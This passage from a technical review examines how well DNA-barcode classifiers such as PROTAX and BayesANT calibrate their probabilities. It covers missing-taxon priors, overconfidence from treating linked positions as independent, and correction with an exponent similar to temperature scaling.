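TIPP alone was underconfident when species lacked references, and using its output as a predictor in PROTAX corrected this. With half the labels wrong, the TIPP and RDP versions of PROTAX were unbiased only on average over the five runs. The cause may be the mislabelling term. In setting 5, the TIPP version tended to estimate *q* as either zero or one, when the true value was 0.5. The versions that included BLAST estimated *q* well. Chance also plays a part, because with 100 test sequences and an accuracy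 near 50%, it can shift the share of correct identifications by about ten percentage points either way.

The test on real data used 336 ITS sequences from the Polyporales, an order of mostly wood-decaying fungi. Finland has 265 known species in this order, of which 162 had sequences, and 89 of those had only one. Somervuo and colleagues removed each sequence from the library and identified it using the rest. For the 89 species with only one sequence, this left no reference for the true species. TIPP and RDP were each right for 71% of the sequences. PROTAX with BLAST and TIPP as predictors was right for 80% and had the smallest bias. Adding RDP as a further predictor did not improve the results.

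This test is not fully independent. Each query was absent from the library when PROTAX classified it, but it had probably helped to fit the coefficients, because the training cases came from the same 336 sequences. The model has only five coefficients for each of its two ranks, plus *q*, so the risk of overfitting is small. A stricter test would also withhold the test sequences from the fitting.

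### Mammals, insects, fungi and bacteria

The 2017 study applied PROTAX to much larger taxonomies. Somervuo and colleagues used seven predictors, having added the number of references in a branch and its interaction with similarity. The number matters because the highest similarity rises by chance as a species gains references. They then classified 1,000 reference sequences from each group and counted those that PROTAX placed with a probability of at least 90%:

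| Group | Taxa in the taxonomy | Share with references | Placed with at least 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects of Greenland | 844 species | 26% | 74% |
| Mammals | 6,675 species | 20% | 46% |
| Fungi | 130,795 species | 15% | 15% |
| Bacteria and archaea | 2,175 genera | 100% | 62% |

The last column measures sharpness, not accuracy. The insect taxonomy covers one Arctic fauna and the fungal one covers the world, so the column also doesn't show that insects are easier to identify than fungi. Sequence length also mattered. When the researchers cut the mammal sequences to 100 letters, to match DNA from the blood meals of leeches, almost none reached 90% probability at species level. One leech sequence had a 43% probability of coming from the giant muntjac, an endangered deer, and a nearest-match program might have reported that species without showing the uncertainty.

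The calibration plots test each rank separately, so they can't directly confirm a species probability of 0.90, which is the product of the probabilities at successive ranks. Over the six ranks of the fungal taxonomy, those probabilities must average about 0.983 to give 0.90.

The validation sequences also came from the same procedure as PROTAX's training sequences, so they contained the same proportion of imitated unknown taxa. The test could therefore reveal a badly shaped formula, but not that this proportion was wrong for the leeches or the sawdust.

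The species-level estimates of *q* were implausibly high for a mislabelling rate, at about 80% for mammals and 60% for fungi. Somervuo and colleagues concluded that the mislabelling term was absorbing the error from using the same coefficients for all genera. PROTAX drops this term when it classifies, which is correct if *q* measures wrong labels but could make the probabilities too high if it measures real uncertainty about the species. The plots showed only small departures from the diagonal, so any such effect was modest on these data.

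### What later versions measured

PROTAX-fungi, the version of PROTAX for UNITE, adds a predictor aimed at mislabelled references. It measures how far the best match stands out from the other references in the same branch, because one excellent match among many poor ones suggests a wrong label. The predictor's weight rises with the number of references compared, from 0.28 for five to 0.60 for 100. Another predictor is the output of SINTAX. For each rank, 5% of the training cases imitated a missing branch, which over six ranks makes 26% of the species unknown (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

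Abarenkov and colleagues compared the calibration of PROTAX-fungi with that of RDP and SINTAX on six kinds of artificial community, each with 1,000 species and ten copies. They measured calibration error with ten equal bins, using the final probabilities, which are the products of the probabilities down the tree. The three programs' errors differed little from phylum to family, moderately at genus level and greatly at species level. PROTAX-fungi had clearly the lowest error where reference sequences were scarce.

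The hardest communities put closed classifiers, which always name a referenced species, at a severe disadvantage. Only a quarter of the species were in the taxonomy and only a fifth of those had a reference, so 95% of the queries came from species without one. To be calibrated, a closed classifier would need an average score of 0.05 or less. The result shows the value of including outcomes for missing taxa more than it shows how well PROTAX-fungi distinguishes a probability of 0.80 from one of 0.90.

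The same model can search for errors in the reference library. PROTAX-fungi flagged about 7% of 210,064 UNITE references because another taxon was at least 100 times as probable as the labelled one. An expert checked some of the flagged cases and confirmed a problem in most of those at phylum to family level, but found no evidence of one in a large share of those at genus and species level. The *Global Spore Sampling Project* (2024) also used PROTAX-fungi to classify airborne fungi, and independent experts checked a sample of the results.

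For animals, Roslin, Somervuo and colleagues (2022), in *A molecular-based identification resource for the arthropods of Finland*, trained a version of PROTAX called FinPROTAX on 37,422 barcodes. They tested it on 10,000 of these, removing each from the references before classifying it. Accuracy was 99.8% for families, 96.8% for genera and 88.5% for species, and they report that the probabilities were unbiased. With a 313-letter fragment, species accuracy fell only to 87.8%.

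Few of those queries can have come from species missing from the library. The library has 3,025 species with a single sequence, so removing the query would leave about 9% of a random sample without a reference for its species. Missing species were far more common in a real insect trap near Oulu. Of the trap's sequences that FinPROTAX placed among the flies with a probability above 0.90, it also assigned 48% to a species with a probability above 0.90, compared with 12% for wasps, bees and ants.

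The trap also revealed a mistake that the library test could hardly have shown. FinPROTAX assigned many sequences to an "unknown order" of insects, and most of them came from two species found in Finland. One was a springtail, which belongs to a different class, and the other was an aphid. The library had no references for the aphid's family but had 490 species from its order, so "unknown order" was wrong. The aphid's barcode was probably so unlike those of its referenced relatives that it resembled the imitated missing orders.

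The springtail illustrates a more general limit of PROTAX, which gives the root a probability of 1 and so treats every query as belonging somewhere in its taxonomy. Laji.fi's *Protax*, the guide to the public service, warns that sequences from outside the insects and arachnids will most likely get a high probability of being an unknown insect, and advises users to filter them out first. The guide also shows the model working as intended on three shield bugs with identical barcodes, where the genus gets a high probability that is split equally among the three species.

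*Exploring and validating observations of non‐local species in eDNA samples* (2023) used PROTAX to check BOLD's matches for species recorded outside their usual range. PROTAX agreed with BOLD on 24 of 84 sequence variants, mostly with probabilities above 0.80. For the other 60, no genus had a probability above 0.50. Low probabilities are appropriate if the references are missing, but the comparison can't show whether the probabilities were calibrated, because the true species were unknown.

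European butterflies provide a better check, at least for the highest probabilities. Dincă, Dapporto and colleagues (2021), in *High resolution DNA barcode library for European butterflies reveals continental patterns*, assembled 22,306 barcodes covering 97% of the fauna. PROTAX gave the correct species an average probability of 95.3%, with 100% for 17,917 specimens and zero for 13. A wrong species can have 100% only if the correct one has zero, so at least 99.9% of the identifications at 100% were right. This is an excellent result for a library with hardly any missing species. Shared barcodes lowered some of the probabilities. The 459 species included 29 pairs or small groups that shared barcodes, and none of the 69 species in them had an average probability of 100%. Dincă and colleagues estimate that 19 of the 29 cases call for further taxonomic research and that the other ten most likely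 have biological causes, such as hybridisation. When a species differed from its nearest neighbour by more than four letters, the average probability of a correct identification was at least 99.9%.

PROTAX-GPU (2024) made PROTAX fast enough for BOLD. It classifies a query against 13 million references in under 40 milliseconds, more than 1,000 times faster than the best earlier version. Li and colleagues describe PROTAX's probabilities as calibrated, but they measured accuracy, perplexity, memory and speed, not calibration. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the average log loss, so a uniform guess among 10,000 species would score 10,000. The published value for species on the Finnish data is about 10³⁵ and is identical for three models with slightly different accuracies, so it is hard to judge the quality of the probabilities from it.

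The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. On the Finnish library, Li and colleagues report more than 97% accuracy at species level, compared with 88.5% in the earlier test, which removed each query from the references. A difference that large would be expected if the queries had stayed in the library. On 7.8 million BOLD sequences, PROTAX-GPU identified about 92% of species correctly, compared with 34% for a simple nearest-match rule. Training on half the data changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The model has only four coefficients for each of seven ranks, so adding more sequences may improve it little. It also assumes that one set of coefficients suits every genus, which is harder to defend for the whole animal kingdom than for the insects of one country.

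## A Bayesian model that gives probability to new taxa

PROTAX leaves its user to choose how often queries should come from unknown branches, whereas BayesANT estimates this from the numbers of sequences and taxa in the reference library. Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2023), in *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding aiding in discovery of new taxa*, the journal version of their 2022 paper, combine a prior probability for each taxon with a likelihood, which is the probability of finding the query's DNA in a member of that taxon. Bayes' rule then gives

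P(taxon *v* | sequence *x*) = P(*v*) P(*x* | *v*) / Σ P(*u*) P(*x* | *u*),

where the sum runs over every possible taxon *u*, including missing taxa, which BayesANT labels "new".

### The chance that the next sequence is new

The prior comes from the Pitman–Yor process, a rule for labelling items one at a time. Suppose the library holds *n* sequences from *k* taxa, with *n*_j of them from taxon *j*. The next sequence then belongs to

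known taxon *j* with probability (*n*_j − σ) / (α + *n*),

a new taxon with probability (α + σ*k*) / (α + *n*).

The discount σ (sigma) is at least 0 and less than 1, and α (alpha) must be greater than −σ. In Zito and colleagues' example, 19 sequences come from four taxa, α is 1 and σ is 0.25. A taxon with 10 sequences has a probability of (10 − 0.25) / 20 = 39/80, and a new taxon has a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.25) / 20 = 1/10. The other three known taxa share the remaining 33/80.

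The discount takes a quarter of a sequence from each known taxon and adds it to the weight of a new one. A taxon with one sequence loses 25% of its weight, while a taxon with ten loses 2.5%. The discount also makes a new taxon more likely in groups with many known taxa. If the same 19 sequences came from 12 taxa, the probability of a new one would be (1 + 12 × 0.25) / 20, or 1/5.

BayesANT chooses the α and σ that make the library's own counts most probable. For a library with two sequences from taxon A and one from B, added in the order A, A, B, the probability of the labels is

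(1 − σ) / (α + 1) × (α + σ) / (α + 2).

The order A, B, A gives the same product with the numerators swapped. The process is therefore exchangeable, meaning that the order in which curators added the sequences makes no difference.

### One process for each rank

A single process would ignore the taxonomy, so BayesANT runs a separate one inside each known taxon, with one pair of α and σ for each rank. Suppose the 19 sequences belong to one family and the four taxa are its genera. The genus with 10 sequences has three species, with 6, 3 and 1 sequences, and at species rank α is 1 and σ is 0.5. Within the family, multiplying down the tree gives these prior probabilities:

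| Outcome | Calculation | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, 6 sequences | 39/80 × 5.5/11 | 0.244 |
| Species B, 3 sequences | 39/80 × 2.5/11 | 0.111 |
| Species C, 1 sequence | 39/80 × 0.5/11 | 0.022 |
| A new species in this genus | 39/80 × 2.5/11 | 0.111 |
| A new genus in this family | 1/10 × 1 | 0.100 |
| Anything in the other three genera | 33/80 | 0.413 |

The factor for a new genus is 1 because any species in it must also be new. Each outcome at the lowest rank is a leaf of the tree. Every known taxon above that rank gets one new leaf, and one more leaf stands for a sequence that fits nowhere in the taxonomy. *A tutorial of BayesANT*, the guide to the software, uses a simulated library whose lowest rank is the family. The library has 1,535 known families and 587 higher taxa, so the program adds 588 new leaves.

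Sharing α and σ across a rank lets poorly sampled groups draw on data from better-sampled ones, but it can also hide real differences between groups. For families in the tutorial's library, the fitted values are 7.91 for α and zero for σ. In an order with 10 sequences, the next sequence then has a 44% chance of coming from a new family. In an order with 1,000 sequences, the chance is below 1%. Because σ is zero, the chance is 44% whether the 10 sequences come from one family or from ten.

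### What DNA to expect from an unsequenced species

For animals, software can align COI barcodes so that position 100 is the same place in every sequence. BayesANT then estimates how often each letter occurs at each position in each species. It starts with four positive numbers, ξ_A, ξ_C, ξ_G and ξ_T, which form a Dirichlet prior and act like sequences counted in advance. If a species has *n* reference sequences, of which *n*_g have the letter *g* at this position, the probability that another member has *g* there is

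(ξ_g + *n*_g) / (ξ₀ + *n*), where ξ₀ = ξ_A + ξ_C + ξ_G + ξ_T.

A new species has no counts, so the probability of nucleotide g at a position is ξ_g / ξ₀. BayesANT treats the positions as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole barcode.

The ξ values come from relatives. For a new species in a known genus, BayesANT uses the sequences of that genus, and for a new genus it uses those of the family. The average letter frequencies among the relatives set the ratios between the ξ values. How much the relatives differ from one another sets the total:

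ξ₀ = (1 − *S*) / (*S* − *m*).

Here *m* is the sum of the squared average frequencies, and *S* is the sum of squared frequencies within each species, averaged over the species. Suppose a genus has two referenced species, and at one position the letter A has a frequency of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, with G making up the rest. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so *m* is 0.58, *S* is 0.66 and ξ₀ is 4.25. The probability of an A at this position is 0.70 for a new species. With the same ξ values, it is 0.76 for a species with one reference that has an A there, and 0.95 for a species with 20 such references.

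Without this borrowing, a new species would hardly ever get the highest probability. If every letter were equally likely in a new species, the right letter would have a probability of only 0.25, even at positions that never vary in the genus. Across 600 such positions, this could make a sequence 4⁶⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, times less likely under a new species than under a well-referenced one.

Fungal ITS sequences vary too much to align reliably. For these sequences, BayesANT can count all the subsequences of a fixed length, wherever they occur, and compare the counts with the frequencies in each species. The tutorial's suggested length of six letters gives 4,096 possible subsequences.

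### From leaves to a reported name

The prior and the likelihood now give each leaf a probability. Take species A from the table and the new species in its genus, and suppose barcodes in this genus vary at 60 positions. At each of these, species A has its usual letter with a probability of 0.95 and a new species has that letter with a probability of 0.70, while the other three letters share the rest equally. If only these two outcomes are possible, the result depends on how many of the 60 letters in the query differ from A's:

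| Differences from A | Probability of A | Probability of a new species |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each extra differing letter divides the odds on A by about eight, so four are enough to turn near-certainty of A into near-certainty of a new species.

BayesANT gives each branch of the tree the sum of the leaf probabilities under it, then starts at the root and follows the most probable branch at each level. If it reaches a new branch, it stops there and reports a new taxon at that rank, such as a new family of moths and butterflies.

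The tutorial tests the outermost new leaf with four artificial sequences, one of them ACGT repeated 100 times. BayesANT assigned all four to a new phylum with a probability above 0.99, although a string of repeats is not a new phylum. RDP and SINTAX often gave similar repeats a high score in Murali and colleagues' test. In the doctoral thesis *Ecological Modeling via Bayesian Nonparametric Species Sampling Priors*, which includes the BayesANT paper, Zito (2023) cautions that poor barcodes and sequencing errors can also produce a "new" label. Unlike PROTAX, BayesANT doesn't use a checklist to separate named species that lack reference sequences from undescribed ones.

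### Does a library predict a trap?

The Pitman–Yor process assumes that the library and the query are drawn from the same source. In *A Bayesian theory for estimation of biodiversity*, Rigon, Hsu and Dunson (2025) state that all models of this family assume the probability of drawing a given species stays the same from one draw to the next. They add that real data often violate this assumption, for example when samples come from different regions.

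A reference library violates it more seriously, because nobody draws its specimens at random. The Finnish library, for example, came from specimens that experts had already identified in museums and private collections. Curators may sequence a few specimens of every species, whether rare or common. The number of references for a species is then a poor guide to how often an agency will catch it.

The estimate for new taxa has the same weakness. Suppose curators sequence three specimens of each of 1,000 species. With such even counts, the best-fitting σ is zero, and α is close to the solution of

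α ln(1 + *n*/α) = *k*,

a formula that Rigon and colleagues connect with Ronald Fisher's work on species counts. Here α is about 525, so the next specimen has a 15% chance of belonging to a new species. If the curators then sequence seven more specimens of each species, α falls to about 277 and the chance of a new species to 2.7%. The only thing that has changed is the sequencing budget. An orchard trap may catch many unreferenced species or none, and neither percentage is evidence about which.

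The Pitman–Yor process can predict too many new species even from a random sample of a single community, because its formula never lets the supply of new species run out. Zito's thesis tests this on 1,829,767 copepods (small crustaceans) from 378 species. Zito fitted several models to a random fifth of the animals, which contained 358 of the species, and predicted the total in the full collection. The Pitman–Yor process predicted 424 species, with a 95% interval of 406 to 446. That is 66 more than in the sample, when the full collection had only 20 more. A model that allows discoveries to stop predicted 368, and its interval of 360 to 384 included the true number. However, Rigon and colleagues note that models with endless new species often predict well for highly diverse groups. The assumption may therefore suit tropical insects better than the well-known fauna of a northern country.

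A wrong prior affects an identification less when the DNA evidence is strong. In the example with 60 variable positions, making the new species ten times as probable beforehand shifts the point where the model switches from A to "new" by only about one letter. The prior would therefore matter mainly for borderline queries. But its influence is this small partly because the likelihood gives the DNA too much weight.

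### Linked positions counted as separate evidence

An animal normally inherits its mitochondrial DNA from its mother as a single block, so the nucleotides at different positions in COI are passed on together. Two groups of relatives can therefore differ at many positions because of one old split, but BayesANT multiplies the probabilities for each position as if the positions were separate pieces of evidence.

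Suppose species A contains two equally common lineages whose barcodes differ at ten positions. Through hybridisation, half the members of species B carry the barcode of A's first lineage, and the other half carry a barcode that differs from it at one position. The agency catches A and B equally often and now has a moth with the shared barcode. Half of each species carries it, so the correct probability is 0.50 for A and 0.50 for B.

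With plenty of references, BayesANT would estimate that each of the ten letters has a frequency of one half in A. It would multiply these frequencies and give the barcode a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, although half the members of A carry it. In B only one position varies, so the model would correctly give the barcode a probability of 1/2. The odds on B would then be 512 to one, so the classifier would report B with a probability of 99.8% and be wrong for half of these moths.

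Small advantages also add up over a long barcode. If each position multiplies the odds of one species over another by an average of 1.05, the odds after 658 positions are 1.05⁶⁵⁸, or about 10¹⁴ to one. In the tutorial, the first test query has a probability of 0.982 for the top family and 0.0055 for the runner-up, a new family in the same order, after a correction that raises every probability to the power 0.1 and rescales them. Without the correction, the odds are about 3 × 10²² to one. The tutorial's sequences are simulated, so such odds may be justified there, but real barcodes with linked positions rarely contain that much independent evidence.

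BayesANT can also model pairs of neighbouring letters, which captures some of the links between them. This would not help with links among ten positions scattered along the barcode. The pairs overlap, so every letter except the first and last enters the calculation twice. Zito's thesis notes that groups of more than two letters require a great deal of computation.

### Calibrated if the model is true

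If the model were true, none of this would be a problem. Imagine a computer that repeatedly draws a taxon from BayesANT's prior and then a barcode from the likelihood for that taxon. Among all the draws that produce a particular barcode *x*, the share from taxon *v* is

P(*v*) P(*x* | *v*) / Σ P(*u*) P(*x* | *u*),

which is exactly the probability that BayesANT reports. Sequences that receive the same list of probabilities therefore come from the taxa in those proportions, and the whole probability vector is calibrated. This is calibration in expectation, because it holds on average over everything the model could generate. A particular trap is only one of those possibilities.

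Simulations of evolutionary trees are consistent with this argument. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reviews studies in which researchers generated data under conditions drawn from the prior. The average probability of the inferred trees accurately predicted the share that were correct. When the researchers used vague priors instead, the average probability could differ from that share.

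Such a simulation checks the mathematics and the program, but not whether the model fits nature. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* gives an example from horseflies. The model's estimates were well calibrated on data simulated from the model, but the trees it generated after fitting differed slightly in shape from those inferred for the real horseflies, which showed that its assumptions about tree shape were partly wrong.

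Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that more data generally doesn't fix this, although it does reduce the influence of a poor prior on the estimated parameters. With another thousand references in the two-lineage example, BayesANT would still estimate a frequency of one half for each of the ten letters and give species B a probability of 99.8%.

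More data can even increase overconfidence when all the available answers are wrong. Suppose we toss a fair coin and consider only two hypotheses, one that heads comes up two thirds of the time and the other that it comes up one third of the time. Both are equally wrong, so chance alone determines which one the tosses favour. Yet each toss doubles the odds in favour of one of them. After 100 tosses, one hypothesis has a probability above 99% in about half of all experiments, and after 10,000 tosses, in about 94%.

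*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) shows that when competing models of an evolutionary tree are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian comparison tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. The paper uses this to explain suspiciously high probabilities in published trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience. A closed classifier also has to choose between nearly equally wrong options when a moth from a missing species is about equally distant from two referenced ones. The new leaves in BayesANT provide a better option, but their likelihood also assumes independent positions, so the split in probability between "new" and a known species can be just as lopsided.

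A more realistic model, such as one that describes how the sequences descend from common ancestors, would remove some of the overconfidence. In *Discovering the unseen*, a comparison of classifiers on both observed and novel taxa, programs that place the query on an evolutionary tree performed best for arthropod COI. Zito and colleagues instead keep the simple likelihood and correct its probabilities afterwards.

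## Correcting overconfidence with an exponent chosen on held-out data

BayesANT's correction has a single setting, the exponent ρ (rho). The program raises the probability of every leaf to the power ρ and rescales the results so that they sum to one again:

corrected *p*(*v*) = *p*(*v*)^ρ / Σ *p*(*u*)^ρ,

where the sum runs over all the leaves *u*. An exponent of 1 changes nothing. A smaller exponent brings the probabilities closer together, and an exponent of 0 would make all the leaves equally probable.

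This correction suits the model's main fault, treating linked positions as separate evidence. The likelihood is a product over positions, so raising it to the power 0.1 makes each position count a tenth as much. A barcode of 658 letters then counts as much as about 66 letters did before. The correction assumes that the model overstates the evidence by the same factor for every query, rather than identifying which positions are linked. Most of its weaknesses follow from that assumption.

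### Choosing the exponent

Zito and colleagues aim for mean calibration on held-out data. They recommend cross-validation for finding the exponent but don't set out a procedure. A laboratory could proceed like this:

1. Run cross-validation on the labelled sequences and store the uncorrected leaf probabilities for each one.
2. If the training folds lacked a sequence's taxon, change its label to the matching "new" leaf, such as a new species in its genus.
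3. Pick a trial value of ρ, correct the stored probabilities, add them up the tree and find the species that BayesANT would report for each sequence.
4. Compare the average probability of the reported species with the share that are right.
5. Lower ρ if the average is too high, raise it if the average is too low, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two agree.
6. Train a final classifier on the whole library and use the chosen ρ for new queries.

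Only the cross-validation is slow, and the laboratory does it once. Trying another exponent requires no further training.

BayesANT chooses names by working down the tree, so changing the exponent ρ can change the names it reports and therefore its accuracy. As a result, there may be no ρ at which the average reported probability equals the accuracy, or there may be more than one. If BayesANT reported the most probable leaf instead, an overconfident model would have exactly one solution, because lowering ρ would steadily reduce the average probability without changing which leaf is highest or how accurate the model is. Zito and colleagues also limit ρ to at most 1, but an underconfident model would need an exponent above 1 to sharpen its probabilities.

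Sampling error in the exponent ρ is small. Suppose 1,000 independent held-out sequences all have uncorrected odds of 3.2 million to one in favour of the reported species, and 82% of the reports are right. Chance variation in that 82% would make ρ uncertain by only about 0.01 either way. A modest amount of held-out data is therefore enough to estimate the exponent for the mixture of sequences it contains.

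The software does not tune ρ itself. Its prediction function, *R/predict.BayesANT.R*, sets ρ to 0.1 unless the user supplies another value. *A tutorial of BayesANT* recommends using this default carefully. It suggests adjusting ρ by eye or, more formally, by cross-validation if the calibration plot strays from the diagonal. Zito and colleagues used 0.1 in both of their Finnish tests and report that values near 0.1 work well with other libraries. The default is therefore a useful starting point, but users who keep it have not calibrated the classifier on their own data.

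### What an exponent of 0.1 does

The correction raises the odds between any two leaves to the power ρ. Odds of 3.2 million to one become 3,200,000^0.1, or about 4.5 to one. If no other leaf matters, the probability of the favoured species falls from 0.9999997 to 4.5 / 5.5, or 0.82. The table gives the corrected probability for other odds between two leaves:

| Odds before correction | Probability with ρ = 0.1 | Probability with ρ = 0.06 |
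|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million to 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 10¹⁰ to 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10²⁰ to 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With ρ at 0.1, a species reaches a probability of 0.99 only if its uncorrected odds are 10²⁰ to one. In the earlier example with 60 variable positions, BayesANT went from near-certainty of species A to near-certainty of a new species when four more letters of the query differed from A. The correction makes this change much more gradual. It lowers the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.61 for a query with seven differences, and raises it from 0.02 to 0.40 for one with 11. Even for a query that matches A at all 60 positions, the corrected probability of A is only 0.87.

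The correction never changes the order of the leaves, as Zito and colleagues point out, but it can change the order of the genera above them. Suppose genus A has one candidate species with a probability of 0.60, and genus B has four with 0.10 each:

| Taxon | Before correction | With ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The species in genus A | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Each species in genus B | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Genus A | 0.60 | 0.23 |
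| Genus B | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The species in genus A is still the most probable leaf, but BayesANT chooses the genus first, so it now reports genus B and one of its species, with a probability of 0.19. In this example, any exponent below about 0.77 makes genus B more probable than genus A. Genus B gains only because it has more leaves, and a genus can have more leaves simply because curators have sequenced more of its species.

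Applying the exponent at each branching of the tree, instead of at the leaves, would avoid the reversal. The exponent would apply first to the genus probabilities, 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and then separately to the species within each genus. The most probable branch at each point would stay the most probable, so the reported names could not change.

The number of leaves also matters when the model is almost certain. Suppose one species has practically all the probability and 1,000 rivals have 10⁻²⁰ each, or 10⁻¹⁷ together. Raising 10⁻²⁰ to the power 0.1 gives 0.01, so the rivals now have a total weight of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, against 1 for the leading species. The leading species' probability therefore falls to 1 / 11, or about 0.09. With 100 such rivals it would be 0.50, and with ten it would be 0.91.

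The tutorial argues that the correction barely changes the overall accuracy because a probability of 1 stays at 1. A probability of exactly 1 does stay there, but this example shows that one extremely close to 1 may not.

Full-length barcodes give some protection, because most species in a library are so unlike the query that their probabilities are far below 10⁻²⁰. If 10,000 rivals had probabilities of 10⁻⁶⁰ each, their combined corrected weight would be 0.01, and the leading species would keep a probability of 0.99. If the laboratory sequenced only a third of the barcode, and the evidence against each rival shrank in proportion, each rival would have about 10⁻²⁰, their combined weight would be 100, and the leading species would fall to 0.01. An exponent chosen for full barcodes may therefore be far too low for short fragments, and one chosen for a small regional library may be too low for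 a worldwide one.

The exponent acts on the prior as well as on the DNA evidence. Suppose two species have identical barcodes and the agency catches one of them nine times as often as the other. DNA can't separate them, so the right probabilities are 90% and 10%. Even if BayesANT gave those values, an exponent of 0.1 would change them to 55% and 45%. In the earlier example of a barcode shared through hybridisation, BayesANT gave species B a probability of 99.8% when the right figure was 50%. The same exponent lowers this only to 65%. One exponent can therefore be too strong for the first pair of species and too weak for the second.

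### Temperature scaling

Machine-learning researchers know this correction as temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends it for neural networks, whose probabilities can become less well calibrated even as the networks make fewer mistakes. Before applying the softmax, the analyst divides each raw score *z* by a number *T*, the temperature. Since

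exp(*z* / *T*) = exp(*z*)^(1/*T*),

this is the same as raising the network's probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them. BayesANT's ρ is therefore the inverse of the temperature, and an exponent of 0.1 is a temperature of 10. Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared and, to their surprise, often the most effective.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling does not change the accuracy of a network with a plain list of classes. This is not guaranteed for BayesANT, because it chooses names by working down a tree.

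Zito and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues for ways to choose ρ, but the two papers have different targets. Temperature scaling picks the value that minimises log loss on held-out data. Setting the slope of the log loss to zero shows what this achieves. At the best exponent,

Σ log *p*(true taxon) = Σ Σ_v corrected *p*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*),

where the outer sums run over the held-out sequences and *p* is the uncorrected probability. The left side adds up the log probabilities that the model gave to the true taxa. The right side is the total to expect if the corrected probabilities are right. Minimising log loss therefore matches an average too, but one in which confident mistakes count heavily.

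Zito and colleagues' target is closer to that of *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023). Expectation consistency also rescales a network's scores by one number, but chooses the number that gives mean calibration on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues derive this rule from Bayesian principles and present it as an alternative to temperature scaling.

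The choice of target can matter a lot. Suppose BayesANT has two candidate species for each of 200 held-out moths. For 100 of the moths, the uncorrected odds are 10²⁰ to one in favour of the reported species, and 90 of the reports are right. For the other 100, the odds are 10 to one, and 80 of the reports are right.

| Rule for choosing ρ | ρ | Probability at 10²⁰ to 1 (90% right) | Probability at 10 to 1 (80% right) | Average (85% right) |
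|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Match the averages | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Minimise log loss | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

A single exponent can't fit both groups. Matching the averages gives perfect mean calibration, but only because underconfidence in the second group offsets overconfidence in the first. The first group still has odds of about 23 million to one, although one report in ten is wrong. Minimising log loss almost corrects the first group but makes the second severely underconfident, so mean calibration fails.

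The log-loss exponent is the better choice if confident mistakes do the most harm. The exponent that matches the averages suits someone who only wants to know how many names in a long list are likely to be right. An analyst can easily calculate both from the same stored probabilities. A large difference between them is a sign that the model is more overconfident for some queries than for others.

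### Results on the Finnish library

Zito and colleagues used the corrected probabilities in both of their tests on the Finnish library, the random one and the harder one that gave every family an equal chance. They compared BayesANT with the RDP classifier and with three variants of BayesANT. One variant models overlapping pairs of letters. The other two have no leaves for new taxa, which makes them closed classifiers. The species-level results were:

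| Method | Random test: share right | Random test: average probability | Harder test: share right | Harder test: average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesANT | 85.2% | 0.82 | 70.6% | 0.70 |
| BayesANT, pairs of letters | 85.4% | 0.86 | 69.8% | 0.74 |
| BayesANT, no new taxa | 83.3% | 0.92 | 59.4% | 0.78 |
| BayesANT, pairs, no new taxa | 83.2% | 0.91 | 59.1% | 0.74 |
| RDP | 83.1% | 0.92 | 58.9% | 0.73 |

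The leaves for new taxa make the biggest difference. Without them, BayesANT's average probability exceeds its accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the random test and 19 in the harder one. In the harder test, nearly two in five sequences came from taxa missing from the training data, and no closed classifier can name those correctly. RDP is also closed and has similar results. Recalibration alone could have lowered the closed classifiers' probabilities, but it could not have added the 11 percentage points of accuracy.

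Allowing for new taxa also lowers accuracy. At genus level in the random test, BayesANT was right for 92.1% of the sequences, compared with 94.3% without new taxa and 94.2% for RDP. Some of the probability given to new genera would otherwise go to the correct known ones.

Modelling pairs of letters hardly changed the accuracy but raised the average probability by 0.04 in both tests. This version counts most letters twice, which makes the evidence for its choices look stronger, so it probably needs a lower exponent than the simpler version.

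RDP's probabilities are poorly calibrated mainly at species level. In the harder test, its average probability was 0.79 for families, with 77.8% correct, and 0.75 for genera, with 72.9% correct. BayesANT's average for families was 0.87, with 82.6% correct, so RDP had the better mean calibration at that rank, though BayesANT was more accurate. A single exponent applies to all seven ranks, so one that makes average probability match accuracy for species may not do so for families.

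The comparison also favours BayesANT because Zito and colleagues corrected its probabilities but left RDP's scores as they were. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares networks before and after temperature scaling, because a general tendency to overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. A similar comparison here would also fit a correction to RDP's scores on held-out data. RDP could then have had good mean calibration at species level too, but it would still have been less accurate. The 2022 paper doesn't give BayesANT's average probabilities without the exponent, so it is unclear how much the correction improved them.

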